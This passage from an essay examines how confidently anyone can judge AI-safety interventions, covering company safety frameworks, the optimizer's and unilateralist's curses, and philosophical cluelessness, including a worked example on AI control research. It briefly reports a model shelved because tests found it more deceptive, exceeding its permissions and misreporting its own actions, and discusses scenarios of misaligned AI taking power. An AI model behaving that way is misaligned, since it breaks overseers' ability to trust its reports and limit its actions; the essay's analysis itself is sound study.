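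The hoped-for agreement about risk did not appear, because the thresholds turned out to be blurry. Anthropic's models became good enough at biology to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, though more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments also moved slowly. According to a report by the research organisation RAND that Anthropic cites, no company can yet achieve the most demanding level of security, which is meant to keep out the best-equipped intelligence services.

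So Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. It now separates what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it has moved the harder safeguards into the second category. It also publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of nonbinding safety goals. OpenAI had loosened its framework in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones.

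Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Williams and Freund reacted similarly at first but came to view the change more favourably. They point out that a footnote in the earlier policy already let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. The earlier policy also discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They think an honest, modest promise is better than an ambitious one the company would not keep. However, they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic still mostly assesses itself.

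Companies have held models back, however. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. Amodei later wrote that the company held it back from February to June and probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and tended to exceed its permissions. It sometimes misreported its own actions. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

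These are successes for internal testing, because a company tested a finished product, disliked the result and gave up a launch. It is less clear how much credit the frameworks deserve. They mainly cover dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons, whereas OpenAI's stated reasons concerned Astra's behavior. Business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back, and after Hugging Face it had a political one too. A better test of a framework would be a model that customers want and that endangers only other people. Mythos comes closer, because many customers would have paid for its abilities. OpenAI released a successor to the shelved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the public waited only weeks.

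It is also hard to know what other companies would have done if Anthropic had never published its policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within months, but the White House had already obtained safety pledges from the leading companies in July 2023, and the British government asked them to publish their safety policies before its summit that autumn. The companies would probably have written something similar anyway, perhaps with less detail.

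A clearer example of copying came in September 2026, when Amodei promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees and Altman made the same promise within hours. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four respected groups, one of which is sending a team of six for four months. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but judges that the access falls well short of what Altman had promised. The groups can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential evidence. Rivals do seem to copy one another's safety measures, but the measures they adopt may fall short of the ones they announce.

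On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on what it calls "super intelligence". The companies agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, although it includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. At the same event Trump described AI as a race with China in which there would probably be no second place, and a company that believes this will find the accord hard to keep.

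### What four cases can prove

In all four cases supporters got visible results, such as scarcer chips, published safety plans, a worried public or better filters against weapons. No one has yet shown that any of these reduced the chance of catastrophe. The further a hoped-for effect was from the original action, the more it depended on people with their own plans, including Chinese buyers, rival companies, investors and the White House.

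Opponents' predictions have not been noticeably more accurate than supporters'. AI companies did not leave California over SB 53. Chinese chipmakers have had four years of protection from American competition, but their customers still want Nvidia's chips. With Mythos, Anthropic gave up months of its lead, then raised more money in its initial public offering than any company had before. Anyone who doubts that these interventions helped should doubt about equally that they did the damage critics expected.

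Four cases would be too few to judge such efforts even if the results were clear. Imagine that half of all attempts to influence AI succeed, and that someone picks four at random. All four would fail with a probability of

0.5⁴ = 0.0625

or about one time in sixteen. So even four plain failures would not rule out a success rate of 50% by the usual standard of one in twenty.

These four are famous because people fought over them, and a quiet rule that worked would attract much less attention, so they aren't a random sample either. They are also connected, and if one turns out to have been a mistake, we may need to judge the others differently. SB 53 requires companies to publish the kind of framework that Anthropic invented. Anthropic weakened its framework partly because governments had done so little. Amodei's case for slowing down relies on a lead over China that he wants chip controls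 to protect.

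## Why estimates of an intervention's value come out too confident

Supporters and opponents of these measures were both too confident. Self-interest explains some of this, but even a disinterested person with honest estimates can become overconfident because of how she combines them or chooses between them.

### Long chains

Take the researcher with a method for catching deception in AI models. The method prevents a disaster only if it works, companies adopt it, it keeps working on later models, it detects the deception in time, and someone with authority responds. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of success if the earlier ones have succeeded.

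0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Each step will probably succeed, but the plan as a whole will probably fail.

People tend to overestimate the chance that every step in a series will succeed and underestimate the chance that at least one of several attempts will. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing marbles from a bag, with each marble put back before the next draw. Most preferred to bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) than on drawing red once from a bag that was half red. They also preferred the 50% bet to a bet on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red (a 52% chance).

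Planners can reply that they have several such chances. If three independent routes to the same goal each have a 33% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 70% of the time.

1 − 0.67³ ≈ 0.70

But routes in AI strategy are rarely independent. If they all require the United States and China to reach an agreement, and the chance of that is 20%, adding more routes cannot raise the total chance of success above 20%.

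Multiplying the chances of each step can also make a plan look worse than it is. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won. A candidate strong enough to survive the early stages was likely to survive the later ones too, so the later chances should have been higher. Similarly, a government competent enough to pass a good AI law would probably be competent enough to enforce it.

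An intervention's value also depends on what happens if one of the steps it relies on fails. For example, OpenAI scaled up GPT-3 without the delay that Amodei had planned, which sped up AI progress and provided little of the intended extra time for safety work.

### The best-looking plan

People who back an intervention have usually considered several and picked the one that seemed best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this selection alone leads them to overestimate the intervention's value.

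Suppose a funder estimates the value of ten plans that are all in fact worthless. Her estimates are unbiased, meaning that her errors average out at zero, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. (The standard deviation measures how widely the errors are spread, and typically about two-thirds of them are smaller than this.) Some plans will look good by luck, and she will choose the luckiest. On average it will appear to be worth about 1.5, and the more plans she considers, the better her favourite will look:

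| Worthless plans compared | Average apparent value of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | About 2 |

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces most of these figures from the original article, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes the last one from a textbook.

This can happen even when the plans have value. The funder's estimate for her favourite plan is at least as high as her estimate for the plan that is actually best, while the favourite's true value is no higher than the best plan's. She therefore overestimates her favourite by at least as much as she overestimates the best plan, and her error about the best plan averages zero.

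Smith and Winkler propose combining the estimate with a prior, which is the value the evaluator would have expected such a plan to have before studying it.

revised value = *w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × prior

*w* = 1 / (1 + (*e*/*t*)²)

Here *e* is the standard deviation of her errors and *t* is the standard deviation of the plans' true values. If the plans differ a lot and she measures them well, *w* is close to 1 and she can take her estimate almost at face value. The ten worthless plans don't differ at all in true value, so *w* is zero and her estimate of 1.5 shrinks to the prior.

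*The best cause will disappoint you*, a blog post by titotal, applies the formula to imaginary charities whose true effects average zero lives saved per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 100. For well-studied charities, the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 50, so *w* is 0.8 and an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. For speculative charities, the errors have a standard deviation of 200, so *w* is 0.2 and the same estimate becomes 50.

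titotal then simulated a choice among 15 charities of each kind ten thousand times. The speculative charities were no better on average, but one of them came out on top 93% of the time, and usually it was the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative charities altogether saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate. Work on transformative AI would count as speculative in any comparison of this sort.

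*The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the curse makes the chosen plan's estimate too high but doesn't necessarily make the plan a bad choice. If all the plans have the same prior and equally large errors, correcting the estimates doesn't change their order. But a funder also has to decide whether the best plan is worth carrying out, and an inflated estimate can lead her to fund something harmful.

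The curse weakens when the options' true values are far apart. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that the average overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54 if three plans have true values one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 if they are three standard deviations apart. A defender of Plan A could argue that a deal between the United States and China would matter so much more than most alternatives that luck hardly affects its rank. That is a fair reply if the plan really is so different, but the evidence that it is comes from the same kind of estimate.

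Shared errors also weaken the curse. If every plan for developing an oil field relies on the same guess about how much oil there is, a bad guess raises or lowers all the estimates without favoring any plan. Many AI plans rely on the same guess about when transformative AI will arrive, so their ranking could be sound even if every estimate is badly wrong.

In practice, the numbers that go into the formula are hard to estimate. A company that runs many online experiments can use all the results to estimate how far to shrink each one, as in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025). Nobody has a comparable set of completed AI treaties to learn from. titotal reports that even the charity evaluator GiveWell, which has much better data, doesn't explicitly correct for the curse. GiveWell does multiply the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13, because most of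 the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment.

For AI interventions, the choice of prior can determine whether the revised value is positive or negative. Suppose a plan has an estimated value of +10 and *w* is 0.2. If the prior is zero, the revised value is +2. But if most such plans do some harm and the prior is therefore −3, the revised value is −0.4.

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−3) = −0.4

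Two people could therefore agree about the evidence for a plan but disagree about whether to carry it out, because one of them thinks such plans usually backfire.

### Many people with the same plan

The unilateralist's curse is similar to the optimizer's curse, but it arises when many people could each carry out the same plan, rather than when one person chooses among many plans. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of scientists deciding whether to publish a discovery that could help someone make a biological weapon.

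Suppose ten research groups have made such a discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. All ten want what is best for the world, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing would be good. The discovery will be published if even one group makes this mistake.

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The groups are each right 90% of the time, and the discovery still gets out about two times in three.

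Plenty of people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, thought a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting, so in 1859 he imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Someone who is alone in wanting to go ahead should therefore suspect that her estimate is the highest partly because it is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious she should be in a simple model where both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. If she is the only person who could act, she should act if her estimate is above zero. If four people could act, each should act only if her estimate is above 1.

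Founding an AI company fits the model fairly well. Many people could have started a safety-minded rival to Google or OpenAI, and only a few had to think it was a good idea for it to happen. Consulting the others who could act would not fully solve the problem because, as Bostrom and his co-authors note, people who decided early on that something was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do it. For example, a vote among the heads of AI companies would leave out everyone who didn't start one because they thought it too dangerous.

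The same arithmetic applies when any one party can block a good action. If ten governments all have to ratify a good treaty, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as bad, the treaty fails 65% of the time. The curse is therefore a reason to be wary of any decision that one party can force on everyone else, including a decision to block something.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority have done much good, such as Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who got doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a habit of conformity might have made history worse, though they suspect that people remember successful rebels better than unsuccessful ones. One reader of the objection suggests a compromise in which people think for themselves but act in agreement with others. The figure of 65% assumes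 that the ten groups make their mistakes independently. People in AI safety have often read the same books and talked to one another, so they will tend to be right or wrong together, which lowers the figure toward 10%.

### Experience without feedback

Practice corrects a lot of overconfidence, but only in some kinds of work. Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgement and Gary Klein for studying the skill of firefighters, so they expected to disagree about which kinds, but they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) concludes that an expert's intuition deserves trust if her field is regular enough to contain reliable clues and she has had a proper chance to learn them.

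A nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit meets both conditions. She has seen many sick babies and soon finds out which ones had an infection, so she can often spot an infection before a blood test shows it. A trader who feels sure about a share price doesn't meet the first condition, because other traders will already have acted on any reliable public clue. In a long study by Tetlock, political experts' long-range forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers.

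Strategists working on transformative AI meet neither condition well. Companies and governments keep changing how they behave, and nobody has yet been through a transition to transformative AI.

Feeling certain about an estimate doesn't show that it is accurate. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could tell how each would perform. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost useless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often comes from how well the information fits together, even if the information is poor. Someone who has heard the same argument for a policy from ten colleagues may feel she has ten pieces of evidence, even though all ten got it from the same essay.

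Some experience is misleading because people's own actions bring about what they predicted. An early 20th-century doctor was known for sensing which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Similarly, a strategist who is convinced that an AI race is inevitable, and founds a company to win it, may help cause the race and then see it as confirming her prediction.

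People working on AI safety now get better feedback, but it doesn't necessarily show them how valuable their work is. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky argues that the field used to consist mostly of theorising and persuasion and now offers many concrete projects with clear goals. An engineer who builds a filter to block questions about weapons, for example, can test it by trying to get past it. That should make her good at building filters, but it won't teach her whether a better filter makes the world safer or mainly helps her company feel justified in selling a more dangerous model. Kahneman and Klein observe that professionals are often expert in only part of their job. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well but be much worse at recognising signs of fraud.

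### Money, status and the wish to matter

Karnofsky was working for Anthropic by the time of the interview. 80,000 Hours notes that his wife is a co-founder and the president of the company, which gives him a large financial stake in its success. He argues in the interview that joining a company like Anthropic can be one of the best ways to reduce the danger from AI. He may be right, but he has a financial incentive to reach that conclusion.

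Most people in AI safety have much less money at stake, and many took a pay cut. But their work may give them friends, a reputation and the feeling that they are helping at a decisive moment in history. A researcher who decided that her field was useless would lose much of this, so she has a motive to examine an argument for that conclusion more critically than one against it. Ngo's charge that the movement did the opposite of what it intended relies partly on this kind of self-deception.

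Even without self-deception, the people doing a job will tend to overrate it. If 100 people honestly assess a project with no real value, 50 might think it would help and 50 might think it would do harm. The first 50 join, and the others find something else to do. A visitor who later asks the staff will hear unanimous support. Funders add to the effect if they mainly support people who believe in their own projects.

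Outside critics could correct this, but they also need a reason to make the effort. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher, said that very few sceptical experts had gone through the best-known arguments for AI risk point by point. By then those arguments had already led donors to give millions of dollars and many people to change careers. Garfinkel still rated AI safety and governance among the best things to work on, though he doubted that there was any certain way to improve the future.

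However, a motive doesn't show that a belief is false. Companies that oppose regulation have even more money at stake than safety researchers do, and a blogger can gain status by attacking a fashionable cause. Knowing someone's motives is a good reason to check their reasoning, and perhaps to give their unsupported judgement less weight, but it can't replace checking. From his interests, you would expect Karnofsky to exaggerate how reliably AI safety work helps, but he is unusually doubtful about it.

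### Harms left out of the calculation

People usually propose an intervention because they have thought of a way for it to help. By then, they have spent a lot of time thinking about that benefit and perhaps none on how the intervention could backfire.

Elias Schmied, who writes about AI safety, tried to correct this in 2026 with a list of ways the field's work could do more harm than good. The political risks include badly written laws that make things worse, efforts to control AI that increase the risk of war between great powers, and activism that turns safety into a partisan issue. Putting AI into fewer hands makes authoritarian rule more likely, but spreading it more widely makes misuse more likely, so a policy that reduces one danger may well increase the other.

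Schmied thinks technical work can backfire too. It can speed up AI development, directly or by attracting money and talent. Work that isn't much use can still make people feel safer than they are. Attempts to control AI systems might make those systems hostile, and if the systems have interests of their own, controlling them could itself be a serious wrong. He also worries that the field will become less honest as it grows and becomes more professional. He left out dangers he considers far-fetched, such as the idea that stories about murderous AI will teach models to behave that way.

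Schmied still thinks there is about a 60% chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far. He adds that he has not thought this through properly and could easily change his mind.

Karnofsky gave a figure that sounds much gloomier. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in July 2025, the host Rob Wiblin asked whether someone with a well-defined AI safety project could be reasonably confident of doing good, with odds of perhaps 60/40, or whether the odds were closer to 51/49. Karnofsky answered, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49." He thought the odds would move closer to 50/50 as people learned of more considerations they had missed.

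One of his examples was alignment research that gets people excited about a method that later fails, when they would otherwise have tried one that worked. Another was a researcher who does excellent work but annoys the wrong person at the wrong time.

The figure is less alarming in context. Karnofsky was talking about people who want to improve the next several billion years, and he said that even distributing malaria bed nets would come out close to 50/50 if one counted the effects on all future generations. He largely agreed with Wiblin that 60/40 was more reasonable for work with a narrower aim. The figure also applied to one person's choice of project. When Wiblin asked about doubling all the work in the field, Karnofsky said the odds would probably be better than 51/49, because the errors of many projects partly cancel out.

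A simple model shows how strong this cancelling could be. Suppose each project has a 51% chance of doing good and otherwise does an equal amount of harm. If the projects are independent, 1,000 of them have about a 73% chance of doing more good than harm in total, and 10,000 have about a 98% chance. But if all the projects speed up AI, and that effect determines whether they do good or harm, then 10,000 projects are no more likely to do good overall than one. Schmied's 60% is about the whole field's record so far, so it is compatible with Karnofsky's lower figure for a single project.

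Karnofsky still urges people to join the field because the stakes are high. If the possible benefit and the possible harm are equally large, a 51% chance of benefit and a 49% chance of harm give a positive expected value.

0.51 × *B* − 0.49 × *B* = 0.02 × *B*

Two per cent of something enormous is a lot, but one forgotten harm could easily account for the single percentage point it depends on.

A list of possible harms can mislead too, and Schmied's list doesn't include how likely each harm is. A strong, specific reason to expect a benefit should outweigh a vague possibility of harm. A firefighter doesn't stop hosing a burning wall because the water might have some effect she hasn't thought of. People also forget benefits. When Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell to find good charities, others told him this was a crazy use of time for anyone who understood AI. He now thinks GiveWell's success helped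 AI safety a good deal.

### The case against too much modesty

Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) argues against responding to all these sources of error by distrusting one's own judgement and deferring to respectable institutions, a habit he calls modest epistemology. He argues that how far to trust an institution depends on its incentives. A large company's share price is hard to improve on, because anyone who spots a mistake can make money by trading on it. But a central banker doesn't lose money by setting a bad policy, and a critic who spots the mistake can't make money by correcting it. Yudkowsky sided with economists who thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and he believes the improvement in Japan's economy after the bank changed course proved them right.

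AI is an even better example for him, because anyone who took their cue from banks and insurers in 2015, as Matthews did, would have ignored it.

It depends on whom one deferred to, though. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced machine intelligence would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. A modest person who adopted that figure would have taken AI risk seriously. The example also relies partly on hindsight. Many small groups have believed that the experts were missing something huge. Picking the one that proved right makes dissenters look wiser than they usually are, for the same reason that the best of ten worthless plans looks valuable.

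Yudkowsky's argument is still a good defence of making confident forecasts about AI. It removes one of the main reasons for doubting them, which was that serious institutions didn't share them. A forecast still needs strong evidence, but the lack of official approval shouldn't count heavily against it.

It gives much less support to confidence in a particular strategy. Yudkowsky himself distinguishes seeing a mistake from being able to exploit it. Someone may correctly believe that houses in her city are overpriced but be unable to profit, because she can't bet against houses as she could against shares. Similarly, governments' failure to prepare for AI was a good reason for somebody to study the problem, but it wasn't evidence that starting a new AI company would help.

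One of the book's examples does involve an intervention. When an ordinary light box failed to cure his partner's winter depression, Yudkowsky filled their home with far more bulbs than doctors recommended, and he reports that it worked. He had good reason to try it without waiting for approval. The bulbs cost only hundreds of dollars, they could see within weeks whether she felt better, and they could have switched the lights off if she didn't. An AI treaty or a new company at the frontier has none of these advantages.

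Deferring to others wouldn't settle the strategy either, because someone who wanted to defer would first have to decide whom to believe. In September 2026 the American president promised to encourage superintelligence, two members of Congress proposed to outlaw it, and the heads of the leading AI companies asked for slower development.

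## Whether anyone can know that an intervention helps in the long run

The president, the members of Congress and the AI executives disagreed about the best course, but they all assumed that someone could work it out. Some philosophers doubt this. They accept that people can partly foresee what a law or treaty will do over the next few years, but doubt that anyone can judge its total effect on everyone, now and in the future.

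In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman described a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. Many generations later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, and Lenman argued that we are nearly always in his position. Anything that affects the time at which a couple conceives a child changes who is born, and that person goes on to change who else is born. Even a trip to the shops can do this by delaying other drivers.

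Lenman was attacking consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. If an action's unforeseeable consequences are far larger than its foreseeable ones, a consequentialist has almost no idea what to do. But the problem also affects anyone who gives consequences some weight, including nearly everyone with a plan for AI.

### Reasons that cancel and reasons that don't

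The usual reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out. Saving a child might lead to a tyrant in the year 2300, but so might letting the child die. Lenman objected that this reply relies on dividing up the possibilities and giving each an equal probability, which is questionable because there are many ways to divide them. A blog post with the same title as his article, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that no such rule is needed. On its view, saving a child is worth one life in expectation until somebody gives a reason to think otherwise, and ignorance of the long-run effects doesn't count as a reason.

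The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves accepted the reply in 2016 for some cases but not others. If you help a stranger across the road, you may change who is born in the next century, but you have exactly as much reason to expect a good change as a bad one. Greaves called this simple cluelessness and thought we could safely ignore it.

In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect an action to help in the long run, specific reasons to expect it to do harm, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is donating to provide bed nets that protect children from malaria. Saving children may make the future population larger, or smaller if parents respond by having fewer babies. A larger population may speed up science or put more strain on governments. These reasons differ in kind and strength, so they don't cancel out by symmetry.

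*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that even the simple ones are a problem. This dispute hardly matters for AI strategy, because the main interventions are all complex cases. A pause, for example, might give alignment researchers more time or let someone less careful take the lead.

### Considerations that reverse the answer

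Thinking longer may not help if each new idea reverses the conclusion. In a 2014 talk, Nick Bostrom called such an idea a "crucial consideration" and gave the example of someone deciding whether to vote.

She should vote, since one candidate is better. But a single vote almost never decides an election, so she should spend the time on something else. However, a president affects millions of people, so even a tiny chance of deciding the result makes voting worthwhile. But her vote can only matter if the election is very close, and then about half the voters must have picked the worse candidate. That means either the candidates are about equally good or voters are bad at telling them apart, so she should stay at home. But she is a better judge than most voters, so she should vote, although most people think that about themselves.

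Each step is reasonable, and each reverses the one before. Someone who stopped after the third step would vote and someone who stopped after the fourth would not, though both would feel they had thought it through. The argument over safety-minded AI companies is similar. Such a company may make its rivals hurry but could also slow down at the critical moment, and nobody knows how many more steps there are.

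### Probabilities without exact numbers

Calculating an expected value requires a probability for every outcome. Greaves and Andreas Mogensen, another Oxford philosopher, considered using imprecise probabilities when any exact number would be made up. This approach represents a person's beliefs as a set of probability distributions, one for each way of weighing the evidence that she can't rule out.

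Suppose a donation is certain to save one life. It also has a long-run effect equal to either saving or losing 100 lives, and the donor can only say that the chance of the good effect is somewhere between 40% and 60%. At the two ends of her range, the expected value is

1 + 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = +21 lives  
1 + 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −19 lives

Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* applies the maximality rule to cases like this. Under this rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability distribution in the set. Here donating has a higher expected value than not donating under some distributions and a lower one under others, so the rule ranks neither option above the other.

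Having no verdict isn't the same as judging the two options equal. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better option. But if the donation saved six lives for certain instead of one, the range would run from −14 to +26, and she would still have no answer.

Mogensen could find no convincing decision theory that accounted for both the long run and the depth of the uncertainty and still supported effective altruists' usual rankings of good causes.

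### The unawareness argument

Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI could cause suffering, has taken this line of thought furthest. In a series of essays in 2025, he argued that the deepest problem is unawareness, meaning that people haven't thought of some of the possibilities that matter and understand the others only in outline. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers a vast number of futures, some much worse than others.

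DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restated the argument in June so that critics could say exactly where it goes wrong. It concerns impartial altruism, which counts everyone's welfare equally wherever and whenever they live. In simplified form it runs:

1. To prefer action A to action B on impartial grounds, a person needs some basis for expecting that an idealised version of herself would give A the higher expected value. This idealised self has the same evidence but can weigh every possible consequence. It isn't enough that A seems good or follows a sensible rule of thumb.
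2. If she understands the consequences too coarsely, she has no basis for expecting A's value to be higher than B's, lower or equal. Neither an exact number nor an informal best guess gets round this.
3. People's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.
4. So nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds.

The first premise is about what counts as a reason, the second about what coarse understanding allows, and the third about how little people know.

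DiGiovanni has two main arguments for the third premise. One is that the possibilities people have thought of are a biased sample. People notice ideas that interest them or that their friends discuss, and they can't tell which way this tilts the sample. For example, campaigning for the welfare of AI systems might prevent terrible cruelty if such systems can suffer, but it might also help a misaligned AI win human sympathy and take power. DiGiovanni sees no principled way to decide whether someone who has just learned of the second possibility should expect the other dangers she hasn't thought of to be worse than she had assumed, or by how much.

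He also argues that dividing the future into finer categories doesn't help enough. Twenty yes-or-no questions about the future, such as whether alignment is hard, give more than a million combinations. No one can assess them all, and each would still cover many different worlds.

### A worked example

DiGiovanni applies his argument to research on AI control, the safe use of AI systems that may be trying to misbehave. He assumes that the future will settle permanently into one of four conditions, and that the research matters only by changing how likely each one is. Here is one set of guesses that he considers reasonable, with value in arbitrary units:

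| Lasting outcome | Change in probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI colonises space | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans colonise space | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 |
| Malevolent humans colonise space | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 |

The research lowers the chance of a rogue AI future by two percentage points and does good overall. Now suppose, with everything else unchanged, that a future run by well-meaning humans is worth only 0.2, perhaps because they are stubborn about moral questions and never correct their mistakes.

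−0.0140 + 0.0020 − 0.0002 + 0 = −0.0122

The same research, with the same success against rogue AI, now does harm. The break-even value for the benevolent human future is 1.42, which falls within DiGiovanni's range of 0.2 to 2. Under the maximality rule, the research is therefore neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

Many readers will object to the second calculation because it values a rogue AI's future at more than three times that of benevolent humans. If the rogue AI future were worth nothing, the research would have a positive total in both versions. But DiGiovanni also gives a pair of estimates that set this value at zero and differ on whether the research works. If the research lowers the chance of a rogue AI future by half a percentage point, the total is +0.0005. If it raises that chance by half a point, for example by making companies complacent, the total is −0.0045. To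 judge whether the research is good overall, someone therefore has to be confident both about which futures are better and about whether the research makes a rogue AI future more or less likely.

DiGiovanni's ranges are, as he says, wild guesses. His example shows that a small change in the numbers can switch the estimated effect of control research between helpful and harmful, but it doesn't prove that the research is as likely to hurt as to help. Readers still have to decide whether the unfavourable numbers are reasonable enough to include.

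### Does a reason have to cover everything?

Several critics reject the first premise. Nate Soares of MIRI argues that people have to choose something, so calling two options incomparable doesn't help. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't give them a reason to pick either option. A traveller at an unmarked fork has to go left or right, but she still doesn't know which road leads to the town.

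Others argue that a person who refuses to rank options can end up worse off by her own standards. Suppose she can't compare a holiday in Rome with one in Oslo, and still can't when the Rome holiday includes free breakfast. She has a ticket for Rome with breakfast and agrees to swap it for Oslo, since she doesn't prefer either. Later she agrees to swap Oslo for Rome without breakfast. Each swap was permissible, but together they leave her with the holiday she started with, minus the breakfast. DiGiovanni replies that this argument works only if her earlier choices have no bearing on her later ones. He finds that assumption much less plausible than his own premise, and it does seem that she could remember the breakfast and refuse the second swap.

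A more common reaction is that the conclusion is absurd, so one of the premises must be false. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares cluelessness to radical scepticism, such as doubt about whether the external world exists. If we could believe only what we can prove to a determined sceptic, we would believe almost nothing, and few people take that as a reason to give up their beliefs. The comparison has some force, but we have better grounds for believing in tables, which we see all the time, than for believing that a treaty will improve the next million years. DiGiovanni points out that nobody perceives an action's total consequences, so a strong feeling that they are good is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it.

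The easiest way to avoid the first premise is to adopt a narrower goal. Someone might aim only to make it less likely that AI kills people now alive, rather than to improve the whole future. Nothing in DiGiovanni's argument counts against this aim, which leaves out most of the consequences that cause the trouble. Karnofsky made a similar concession when he allowed better odds for work with a narrower goal. But the usual case for putting AI ahead of other causes relies heavily on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and someone with this aim can no longer appeal to them. She also still has to show that her intervention lowers the risk she cares about.

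### Is a best guess good enough?

Gregory Lewis, who has written about cluelessness for effective altruists, disputes the second premise. He sees nothing wrong with giving an exact number while admitting it is shaky. In December 2017 he was asked to forecast whether any of the 27 other EU countries would schedule a referendum on leaving the union or the euro by the end of 2018. He knew little about the politics of most of them and said 10% without looking into it. No country scheduled one. Lewis and other amateur forecasters beat chance on many such questions. He thinks judging the long run is harder but not different in kind, so our guesses about it should also be better than nothing.

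DiGiovanni replies that nobody has checked such guesses about the long run, and that they may reflect our biases rather than the truth. The evidence on forecasting gives him some support. Lewis's successes were forecasts of events rather than estimates of an intervention's effects, and even specialists badly misjudged the effects of the gym programmes.

In another essay, *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni argues that the case for always having definite beliefs is weak to begin with. He thinks an exact number is arbitrary, because the person who names it has no reason to prefer it to many others.

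Lewis's best argument is that the same complaint applies to sets of beliefs. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin, so her set of beliefs includes every possible view about it, even views that evidence barely changes. If she tosses the coin a thousand times and it always lands heads, her set still contains a view on which the next toss will probably be tails. To learn anything, she must exclude the views most resistant to evidence at the start. But then she has to decide how resistant is too resistant, and that choice looks about as arbitrary as picking a number. Under the maximality rule, including or excluding a single view can change the verdict.

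Michael Dickens, who entered the competition described below, thinks the argument proves too much, since people eat sandwiches without knowing every way that could go wrong. Richard Ngo has made a similar point about everyday decisions. DiGiovanni accepts that everyday decisions differ from these interventions only in degree, but he thinks two actions become incomparable once the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. We know how sandwiches affect the body and have eaten thousands of them safely, so eating one is well short of that threshold. The exact threshold is unclear, but actions can still fall on different sides of it.

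### How ignorant are we?

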